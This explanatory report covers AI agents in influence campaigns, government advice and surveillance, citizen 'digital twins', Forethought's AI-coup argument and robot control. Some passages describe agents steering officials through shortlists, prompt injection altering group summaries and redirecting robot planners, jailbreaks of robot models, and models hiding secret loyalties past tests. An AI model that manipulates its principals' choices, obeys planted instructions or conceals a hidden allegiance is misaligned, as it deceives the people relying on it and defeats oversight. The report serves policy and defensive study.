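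The Iranian campaign had a larger audience. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted memes and criticism of Republicans. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, according to Frenkel and colleagues. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a closely matching network with 79,400 Instagram followers. Meta removed only 35 accounts from that network and says that some of the content was AI-generated, but does not say that agents ran the accounts. If the two are the same campaign, the evidence that it ran autonomously comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. Followers also may not have read or believed the posts.

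Meta describes a different commercial operation in Israel that automated the mutual amplification step. Its software used an AI service to mass-produce relevant comments, which hundreds of fake accounts posted on the main accounts' posts. The network targeted several countries, including France before its 2026 municipal elections, and had about 248,000 followers on Instagram. People still designed the campaigns, probably for several clients. Every influence network in Meta's report used generative AI in some form, but the company had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale".

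### Where the audiences came from

AI companies can see what operators ask their models to do, so they can better see how the work is divided. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its Claude models. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* summarises two more cases, which OpenAI published in October 2026.

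Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades people. In the table, the first six rows come from Anthropic's report and the last two from OpenAI's.

| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
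| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Chose the messages and hashtags | One |
| News sites for hire, run from France | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages for some 70 sites | Ran the business and took different sides for different audiences | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Built software to target voters and manage about 1,000 fake accounts | Sold the service and set its targets | Two |
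| Iranian exile group | Wrote posts and chatted while impersonating a real activist | Reviewed and approved content | Two |
| Partisan fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote stories in fixed batches for automated publishing | Built and started the system | Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, and scored staff | Supplied talking points and broadcast the material | Four |
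| Iranian fake journalists | Edited articles and drafted pitches to editors | Posed as reporters; real outlets published the articles | Four |
| Russian fake think tank in Latin America | Wrote mainly internal reports | Local staff did interviews and wrote most of the original content | Five |

The Bangladeshi operation was among the most automated. One person wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. The system, which Anthropic calls semi-autonomous, produced at least 300 false stories. But it apparently repeated a fixed series of steps, and no agents studied the audience's reactions and adjusted the campaign, so it lacks the adaptation that defines a swarm.

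The exile group's agent came closer in one respect, because it talked to people. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy that person's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The agent also kept long-term memory files, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session, though a committee still reviewed the work.

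The Russian think tank had the widest reach, although AI did little of its public work. It employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. Politicians in several countries commented publicly on its material, and Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* reports that the operation fuelled a public dispute between Ukraine and Poland. The Iranian fake journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their batches of AI-written social media comments attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

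Eight selected cases can't establish a general rule. A fairly simple explanation for the pattern is that a radio station or news site already has an audience, while a new fake account has to find one. Agents make it cheaper to produce posts and keep accounts active, but the less successful operations could already do both.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but says it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, the best-known earlier case, gives this doubt some support. People ran it by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. More recently, Kalla's eight-week experiment found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had little effect even on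 people who used it regularly.

Many of the 2026 campaigns reached few people. Frenkel and colleagues' sources called the agent-run ones crude. OpenAI said that two China-linked campaigns about tariffs and data centres had little or no real-world effect (HNGN, *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says*, 2026). Meta said that a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia had about 200 followers on its Facebook pages and a similar number on Instagram. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to be the more immediate problem, because people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to real accounts.

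This makes it unlikely that swarms secretly decided an election in 2026, but it is weaker evidence about what swarms could do. Investigators can only report the operations they find. Anthropic stopped several before they had built an audience, which partly explains their low engagement. The most autonomous campaigns reportedly used open models on private computers, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what operators do.

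Operators' own figures are weak evidence of a campaign's effect, because operators have reasons to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views that Anthropic could not verify. The Russian think tank's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

Small online audiences may also matter more in some places than others. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder and colleagues point out that this minority includes many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who shape debate offline. A false consensus could therefore reach radio listeners who have never seen the original posts or any of the clues that might have exposed it.

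A swarm could also do damage without persuading anyone. People who know that fake accounts are common may dismiss real opponents as bots or stop joining public discussions. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, some operators may even welcome being exposed. They also warn that thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician into leaving public life. The conversation experiments tested none of these effects.

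### What the defences cost

Platforms can look for signs of coordination, such as accounts acting together more often than chance would explain, without having to decide which political claims are true. Meta says that behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts still expose AI-run networks, however convincing their posts are. Meta is assessing its own work, but its removal of most of IntelEye's accounts is consistent with the claim.

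Platforms that look for coordinated posting will sometimes punish real people, since genuine protest movements also coordinate and post in bursts. Suppose a platform has 100 million genuine accounts and 100,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine accounts. It will flag 90,000 fake accounts and 500,000 genuine ones, so about 85% of the flagged accounts will belong to real people. The platform can demand stronger evidence and miss more fakes, or it can pay people to review each case. Detection is also likely to work less well in languages for which developers have little data, including many African languages.

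Platforms may not want to look very hard for fake accounts, because these accounts can increase the engagement figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want mandatory monitoring with public audits. They acknowledge that a government could use such a mandate to punish platforms it dislikes.

Provenance checks establish where an account or piece of content came from. One of the Iranian fake journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency information showed the account was based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The same kind of disclosure could endanger a dissident who is hiding from a government. It would also have done little against the Russian think tank, whose reports really came from researchers in Latin America.

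A stricter approach is to require proof that an account belongs to a human. In a privacy-preserving version, a trusted organisation would check once that a person is real and has not already registered. It would then issue a cryptographic credential, which a platform could verify without learning the person's name. This would make it much harder for one operator to open a thousand accounts, while still letting people post anonymously.

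But millions of internet users have no official identification, and checking faces or fingerprints instead creates a new privacy risk. Criminals can steal verified accounts. A credential shows only that a person holds the account, and that person could still post AI-written text. Banning all AI-written posts would exclude people who openly use an agent to overcome a language barrier. Schroeder and colleagues suggest small subscription fees as an extra deterrent. At $1 a month per account, IntelEye's 10,000 accounts would cost only $10,000 a month, which a state could easily afford, while the fee would be too much for some ordinary users.

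Governments or platforms could also deploy openly labelled agents to answer false claims. Schroeder and colleagues consider this perhaps their most dangerous proposal, because a government could use the same agents to drown out its critics. They would allow it only under independent oversight and only where investigators had verified manipulation.

They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. Informal sharing already works to some extent. Meta found the fake Israeli think tank after a tip from OpenAI, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation the same way. Common standards might also resolve discrepancies like the one between the officials' and Meta's descriptions of the Iranian campaign.

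An observatory would need data about real users from the platforms, which creates a privacy risk even if only approved researchers can see it. Careful verification also takes time, and a report published after polling day can't help voters. But publishing too early could help operators who sell influence, because wrongly crediting one of them with swaying a debate would give it free advertising.

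## What happens when AI agents advise officials, decide for them or represent citizens?

The landowner's swarm had to mislead a councillor from outside. An agent that works for the council could do so more easily, because the councillor has asked for its help. Governments can give such agents a growing role in decisions, from advising officials to doing part of their jobs or speaking for the citizens they serve. With each step, fewer people have to agree to a decision, which matters most when somebody in power gives an unlawful order.

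### How a shortlist can settle the outcome

When the council voted on how full to keep its reservoir, it chose only from the levels that the agent had listed. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) calls control over the available options "selection power". An agent has this power if it determines which options to generate, which to show, and what reasons to attach to each.

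Suppose 12 companies bid to repair the dam, the agent shortlists three, and an official always picks the one she likes best. To get a particular company chosen, the agent only has to list it with two companies that she likes less. That works for every company except her two least favourite, so the agent can steer the contract to any of 10 companies. With a shortlist of five, it can still choose among eight. The agent would need to predict her preferences, but her past decisions are probably in the files it reads.

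Checking the shortlist won't reveal the problem, because every bid on it may meet the rules and come with a sensible explanation, and the log may be complete. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment". The bias lies in which bids the agent left out, so an auditor would have to compare many shortlists with the full sets of bids. An agent that learned to shortlist from past winners could keep excluding new companies even if it had no hidden goal and nobody intended that result.

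The two researchers would let the agent reason freely but have separate software generate and narrow down the options. In their tests on financial scenarios, this stopped the agent from guaranteeing a particular outcome, although the results still concentrated on some options. Government decisions may be harder to handle this way because someone must first define which options are admissible, which is fairly easy for bids but much harder for flood policy.

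### Does biased advice change decisions?

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how slanted advice affected 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant acted as a mayor and divided a city's remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They submitted a first budget to a chatbot, discussed its feedback and then submitted a final budget. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest.

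Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and added 5.5 points to veterans and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and added 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. In a $100 million city budget, the Democrats' changes would move more than $8 million after conversations that averaged about five messages.

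The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. About 54% of participants with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and noticing it made no significant difference to their choices. The finding about noticing is weak evidence because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

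In a second task, participants asked about unfamiliar issues. On those that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left. An office therefore can't assume that instructing its agent to be impartial will make the advice impartial.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Officials know their own budgets better and have to answer to colleagues and voters, so their opinions might shift less. But the newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 shifted opinions on tuition and wages by more than 10 percentage points, and a busy official may read advice less carefully than a paid participant.

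Most use of AI for advice also falls short of handing over a decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, reserve "delegation" for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, a minister delegates when approving an AI's recommendation after a glance, but not when asking it for background facts. They acknowledge that most existing studies measure people's willingness to use AI or their reported use, so nobody knows how common delegation is.

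Another risk appears only when many officials use the same adviser. Suppose 100 councils each ask an AI agent about flood policy, and the advice is wrong 10% of the time. If the councils use unrelated agents, about 10 will get bad advice, and their neighbours' results may show them the mistake. If all 100 use one model that makes the same error everywhere, there is a 10% chance that they all get bad advice. The average number of errors is the same, but when the shared model is wrong, no council has a better result for the others to learn from. Differences in local data and instructions would weaken this effect.

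Advice from an AI can be better than what an official had before. Councillors in a small town with no hydrologist, for example, may otherwise rely on a single contractor's opinion. An imperfect agent that lists several options could give them more choice, but only if someone on the council has the time and information to disagree with it.

### When software does the official's job

Governments automated decisions about citizens long before language models. The usual cautionary example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019. It compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where details were missing, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

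If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the software would divide that income by 26 fortnights. It would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported no income, and then calculate a debt. The agency expected the person to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on such averages alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites the later Royal Commission's report as documenting large-scale harm from automated decisions made without adequate legal control.

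Robodebt used ordinary arithmetic, so a more capable model would not by itself have prevented it. The scheme's rule was wrong, and the software applied it to everyone before courts had examined it. An official making the same mistake by hand would have harmed far fewer people before anyone noticed.

Governments are also starting to use AI to draft laws and award contracts. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help draft laws, track their effects and suggest changes. People still enact the laws, but the suggestions may determine which laws they reconsider. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. Diella had previously helped citizens use an online portal for government services.

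Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software can't take bribes. But the people who write its scoring rules or supply its data still can, and a corrupt choice of rules could affect every tender instead of one. When the government announced the appointment, it did not explain what human oversight Diella would have. The appointment is evidence of what the government intended, but it doesn't show that an AI system has chosen a contractor without human approval.

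### Choosing whom to investigate

The clearest recent cases of AI doing officials' work involve surveillance. Anthropic found them among the misuse of its Claude models it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes several.

In Mali, a consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. In China, officials used Claude to analyse social media posts, rate their political sensitivity and pick possible targets for "control", which could mean closer monitoring or coercive questioning. Iranian operators used Claude to help build a browser extension that collected the identities of social media users.

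Officials apparently kept the final say over the Chinese targets, since the model proposed them and did not question anybody. But a single religious affairs intelligence office there had replaced "many teams of analysts" and produced thousands of investigations a month. Suppose the office has ten officers who each work 160 hours a month, and the AI assistant produces 3,000 investigations in that time. Even if the officers did nothing else, they would have 32 minutes to check each one. People under investigation are unlikely to find out, let alone learn that an AI system suggested the investigation, so they have little chance to appeal.

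Anthropic could overrule these systems only by withdrawing its own model. It banned the accounts, including one building a commercial platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, which it caught before the platform began operating. After the ban, Mali's government ran its system locally with other models, according to Axios. None of the surveillance cases involved Claude's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The operators needed only Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

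Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He may be right about the categories of people they target, but cost partly determines whom they investigate within each category. A government that could afford to investigate only the leaders of a banned religious group may be able to investigate every member once compiling a file on each person costs almost nothing.

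### Is it a decision if no official made it?

Appeals against the government usually begin with a decision that somebody can challenge, but it isn't always clear that an automated output counts as one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a letter that appeared to waive interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. A computer had produced the letter from information an official entered into a template. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest.

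Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and no official had concluded that the taxpayer should be let off the interest. The third judge disagreed, reasoning that the legal meaning of "decision" has to change as governments automate.

The consequences are awkward whether or not an agent's output counts as a decision. The dam's agent might email a farmer to promise compensation for a flooded field without anyone at the council reading the message. If the email is not a decision, the farmer can't rely on what the council appeared to promise. The same reasoning could make it harder to challenge a harmful output, because there would be no decision for a court to review. If the email is a decision, the council has to honour a mistaken promise that no person made, perhaps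 thousands of times.

Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Legislatures can remove some of the legal doubt about officials' use of programs by passing laws that treat an authorised program's output as the official's decision. But an agent that chooses its own steps might do something nobody authorised.

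Blycha and colleagues call this problem the "legal attribution gap". Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to access a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority to act. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, with software that checks the agent's legal authority each time it acts. This would help a citizen find the responsible body, though it wouldn't show a court whether a particular output was fair.

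### Agents that predict a citizen's views

An agent could also work for a citizen instead of the government, by voting or arguing on that person's behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, examines "digital twins", models that represent a person's political preferences. Augmented democracy is the idea of using such software to let people take part in many more decisions than they could manage alone.

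In elections, a party offers a bundle of policies, so a voter who likes its health policy but not its tax policy has to accept or reject both. A twin could express a view on each policy separately, without its owner having to read hundreds of proposals.

Gudiño-Rosero's test of individual twins used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67. The researchers trained language models on the choices, age, sex, education, location and political orientation of half the participants. They then gave the models the same types of personal details about the other half and had them predict which policy each person had picked from each pair.

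The four best models were right about 69% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They usually did better than a simple rule that assumes people on the left always choose the left-wing candidate's policies and people on the right always choose the right-wing candidate's. Still, an agent that is right 75% of the time would cast one in four votes wrongly. The models were given only each person's background, so they would give the same answer for two people with identical details, even if their beliefs differed. A twin that also learned from its owner's past choices should do better.

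Errors in predicting individuals' choices matter less when the aim is to estimate what the public wants. The choices of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all participants. Adding predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75%.

However, averages are reliable only if the errors fall evenly across groups, and here they did not. All six models tested predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Suppose 500 liberals favour a policy and 500 conservatives oppose it, and that agents vote correctly for 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives. The policy would get 400 votes from the liberals' agents and 150 mistaken votes from the conservatives' agents, so it would pass by 550 to 450 although the people are evenly split. These accuracy rates are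 hypothetical, but the result would favour the liberals whenever their agents were more accurate.

The models in the Brazilian test date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones might be more accurate. But the unevenness may persist, since a similar pattern appeared in the thesis's more recent test on political parties. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes, speeches and party documents between 2003 and 2023. Each party's agents then helped a mediating model draft a joint statement on proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The agents rated how well that statement and the party's real press release represented them.

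| Party | Proposals on which the AI statement covered more of the party's internal groups | Correlation between agents' ratings and ratings based on lawmakers' own speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |

The right-hand column measures how closely the agents matched the real lawmakers' views, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The agents for the conservative Swiss People's Party matched their lawmakers much less well than those for the Social Democrats. Weak matches also cast doubt on some of the results in the middle column. The Centre's AI statements did well on nine out of 10 proposals, but the agents that judged them only weakly matched the party's real lawmakers. Parties also use press releases to present themselves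 as united, so it's not surprising that the releases leave out internal disagreements.

Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may vary more, or that right-leaning speeches describe the world more often than they call for a particular action, which would make positions harder to extract. Skewed training data could also be a cause.

### Agents that argue for a citizen

An agent can ask for a person's opinion instead of predicting it, and then argue for that opinion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November 2026 by Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. The task was to divide a budget among four AI policy priorities. On privacy, for example, these included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

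Each of the 746 American participants went through three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant debated with four AI agents that played other citizens, and a further AI agent drafted the budget.
- **Representation:** An agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **A single AI:** One model interviewed the participant, considered four mock interviews and wrote the budget by itself.

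Participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction rating of 7.6 out of 10, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but some were less happy, including one who felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

People therefore preferred to speak for themselves, but a representative was a reasonable substitute. The experiment doesn't show that such a representative can replace debate among citizens, because even the direct discussion was with AI agents. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare representation with a discussion among humans. Satisfaction is also a limited measure, since a person can be happy with a budget that serves them badly.

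Anthis and colleagues used simulated citizens to find out what gives an agent influence. They ran nearly 6,000 debates and scored how close each final budget came to what each citizen wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the citizen's preferred amounts and the final ones. If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score is 80.

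Agents got closer to their citizen's wishes when the citizen told them to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 did best and Mistral Large worst. Human meetings favour confident and high-status speakers, and agents could reduce that advantage because they debate in text under aliases. But people who write better instructions or pay for a better model might then gain the advantage instead. If everyone then made their agent more stubborn, the debate could stop producing compromises.

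Agents can also agree too readily. In earlier trials, they wrote a policy in words instead of dividing a budget, and every debate ended at the first opportunity because the agents had already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets partly to force real trade-offs.

A participant might also attack the process through prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI inside what looks like an ordinary contribution. Gudiño-Rosero tested this using opinions about public policy written by groups of British participants, with a model summarising each group's consensus. When one contribution contained an injected instruction, the position in a small Llama model's summary changed 57.9% of the time. Closely divided groups were the most vulnerable. A set of defences cut the rate to 20.2%, but it also changed about 15% of the summaries when nobody was attacking.

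### More participation or less practice?

Anthis and colleagues make a fairly strong case for wider participation. Few people have time to attend meetings on technical subjects, but an agent could attend hundreds on their behalf. It could also take part in discussions that involve confidential information, which a government could not show to thousands of citizens. An imperfect agent may be the only representation available to someone who now has no say between elections.

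The main risk might be what Gudiño-Rosero calls "political deskilling." Citizens who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what the agents are voting on, and would then be less able to notice a mistake or change their own minds. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis argues for this risk but does not measure it.

Anthis and colleagues found that participants who argued for themselves changed their own preferred budgets slightly more than those represented by an agent, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. The difference is too small, and the experiment too short, to show what years of delegation would do. Delegation might even increase people's political knowledge if their agents regularly explained the other side's best arguments to them.

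Storing citizens' detailed preferences is also dangerous because a government could use them to find and pressure its opponents. Gudiño-Rosero recommends that citizens control their own agents and the data behind them. If that proves too difficult, the thesis suggests modelling elected representatives from public records instead and using the results only to inform human decisions.

### If nobody is left to refuse

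A citizen's agent could at least object to what the government does. Officials and soldiers can do more, because the government needs them to carry out its orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is about what could happen if AI systems replaced them. This part of its argument rests on five premises:

1. Rulers need many people's cooperation, and some of those people would refuse a plainly unlawful order.
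2. AI systems will become able to do those people's jobs.
3. Governments and armed forces will replace enough of them.
4. The replacements will obey a leader even when an order is unlawful.
5. Courts, legislatures and rival powers will then be unable to stop that leader.

If all five are true, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

The first premise is true of every government so far, but people are an unreliable safeguard. Australian officials ran Robodebt for years despite early legal advice that cast doubt on it, and soldiers have carried out many unlawful orders. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Human staff do add uncertainty, because a plotter can't know in advance who will refuse or tell a journalist.

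Forethought concedes that the second premise requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or 10 years, but opinions vary widely. Physical work may take longer to automate, and someone would have to repair the robots. Automating office work doesn't require robots, however. When the Chinese intelligence office replaced teams of analysts with an AI assistant, it also removed many people who could have leaked its files or refused to compile them.

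Whether governments will replace enough people depends on politics as well as technology. Legislatures control budgets, staff can resist, and generals have good reasons to distrust a weapon that might fail. Forethought expects competition to overcome some of this caution, for instance if a rival country automates first. A leader might also promote automation as a way to improve services or cut costs, and opponents could struggle to say which job cut goes too far.

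The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because developers can train AI systems to refuse. Forethought agrees that systems won't be blindly loyal by default and that there will be pressure to make them follow the law. A well-trained system might refuse more consistently than a frightened conscript. But one model may do the work of thousands of officials, so its copies are likely to all refuse or all obey. Forethought imagines a military system that its developers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

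A leader could also choose a different system. Mali's authorities did so when they lost access to Claude, and the groups that ran influence campaigns had reportedly turned off their models' safeguards. Forethought also raises the possibility of secret loyalties, in which a developer builds a model that passes its tests but later serves one person. Researchers have demonstrated models that hide a goal in this way, though not in a working army. But a system that refused orders too readily could block an elected government from acting lawfully, since the legality of an order is often disputed.

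As for the fifth premise, courts, opposition parties and other countries would have their own AI systems. A leader would find it much harder to prevail if several companies offered similarly capable models. Forethought therefore considers the risk highest when one project is far ahead of its competitors and its leaders or a few officials can keep the best systems for themselves.

Someone who gave each of the last four premises a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion a probability of about 6%. These figures only illustrate how a person can doubt every step and still take the argument seriously. The weaker conclusion that AI could make repression easier requires only that a government automate the work of watching people, and the surveillance cases suggest that some have begun to do so.

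Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to let outsiders test their models for secret loyalties and to include rules against helping with coups in the models' instructions. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, so it urges governments to adopt them before AI systems can give meaningful help with a coup, while leaders still can't be sure who would end up in control.

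## What can go wrong when AI agents control robots and vehicles?

The robot soldiers in Forethought's coup scenario do not exist yet. But AI agents already direct robots that fetch objects and tidy rooms, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. These machines usually move without a person approving each movement, so a mistake early in a series of decisions can lead to a spill, a crash or an injury.

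### From camera to motor

A robot carrying a mug of coffee from a kitchen counter to a table works in a loop. Software uses readings from its cameras and joint sensors to estimate the situation, such as where the mug is and whether anyone is close by. A planner selects the next step, perhaps gripping the handle. A low-level controller calculates how far each motor should turn, and the motors (the robot's actuators) move the arm. The sensors then take new readings, so the robot can correct its grip if the mug has slipped. Engineers call this feedback. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described it in 1948 as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

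When a robot uses a language model, the model usually does the planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one such system from Google DeepMind. A planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches video, talks with the user and breaks a job into steps. It passes each step to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. A smaller VLA model can run on the robot itself, so the robot can move without waiting for a network connection.

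Developers separate the planner from motor control mainly because large models are slow. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, used a language model to drive simulated cars. Their computers needed an estimated 10 to 15 hours to produce 13,200 decisions, running three at a time, or roughly 8 to 12 seconds per decision. The simulation could wait for each decision, but a real car at 30 km/h would travel 70 to 100 metres in that time.

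Newer planners are much quicker, though still imprecise about time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model's estimate of when something happened in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for choosing the next step in a job, but a robot that reacted nearly a second late would be far too slow to catch a slipping mug, so a faster controller has to do that.

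Driverless cars go through the same loop, but unlike a language-model agent, a robotaxi runs software specialised for driving and operates only in areas and conditions that its developer has approved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the planner's limits, prohibits using the planner in transport, health care and other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Robotaxi crashes are therefore weak evidence of how well language models judge danger, and poor test scores for language models are weak evidence about robotaxis.

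### How an ordinary command turns dangerous

An AI agent can misjudge its situation. In June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car that mistakes a closed ramp for an open one can drive in among workers and machinery even if it steers and brakes perfectly.

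A plan can also ignore the physical properties of objects. A robot's plan to give a child a cup of coffee may be complete and feasible, but the coffee may be hot. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both. Its planner has to judge which boxes are too heavy from a picture that doesn't show their weight.

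Sometimes an AI agent causes harm because it lacks a fact about the robot's surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B et al., 2026) points out that "move forward" is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A filter that looks for harmful text would allow the command in either case. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that puts a can on a table, 2 cm from the edge. In an empty office this hardly matters, but in a kindergarten a running child may bump the table and bring the can down.

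Delay can make a correct decision useless. If a robot detects a child one second late, an arm moving at one metre per second has already travelled a metre. Hardware can also cause delay, for instance when an overheated brake responds too slowly to a command the software sent in time.

An outsider might also plant an instruction in the material a robot receives. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses a robot whose planner runs in a company's data centre and receives material from users, cameras and outside websites. The planner could treat text from any of these sources as part of its task and, for example, send a delivery robot into a restricted area. Nothing in this design independently checks what a command means between the user's request and the robot's motors. The paper analyses a model system and doesn't document attacks on working robots,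 but it shows why developers might add a runtime monitor, a separate program or device that blocks unsafe commands.

A harmful request may look harmless. For example, "Put that box in front of the door" sounds like an ordinary instruction, but it could be an attempt to block a fire exit. Huang and colleagues' survey reports that researchers have got robots run by language models to carry out harmful commands despite the models' safety training.

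### Do robot models recognise danger?

Early results were encouraging. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test that included questions based on injuries that hospitals had reported. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, which were already fairly old, agreed with the reference answers about 90% of the time.

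In the second version, from September 2025, models' scores varied widely with what they were asked and whether they were shown text or video. Jindal and colleagues gave models 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures paired with a rule about the robot's limits. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The three leading models identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. They did worse at judging what a proposed action would do, where the top score was 74%, and worse still with video, where GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than on text.

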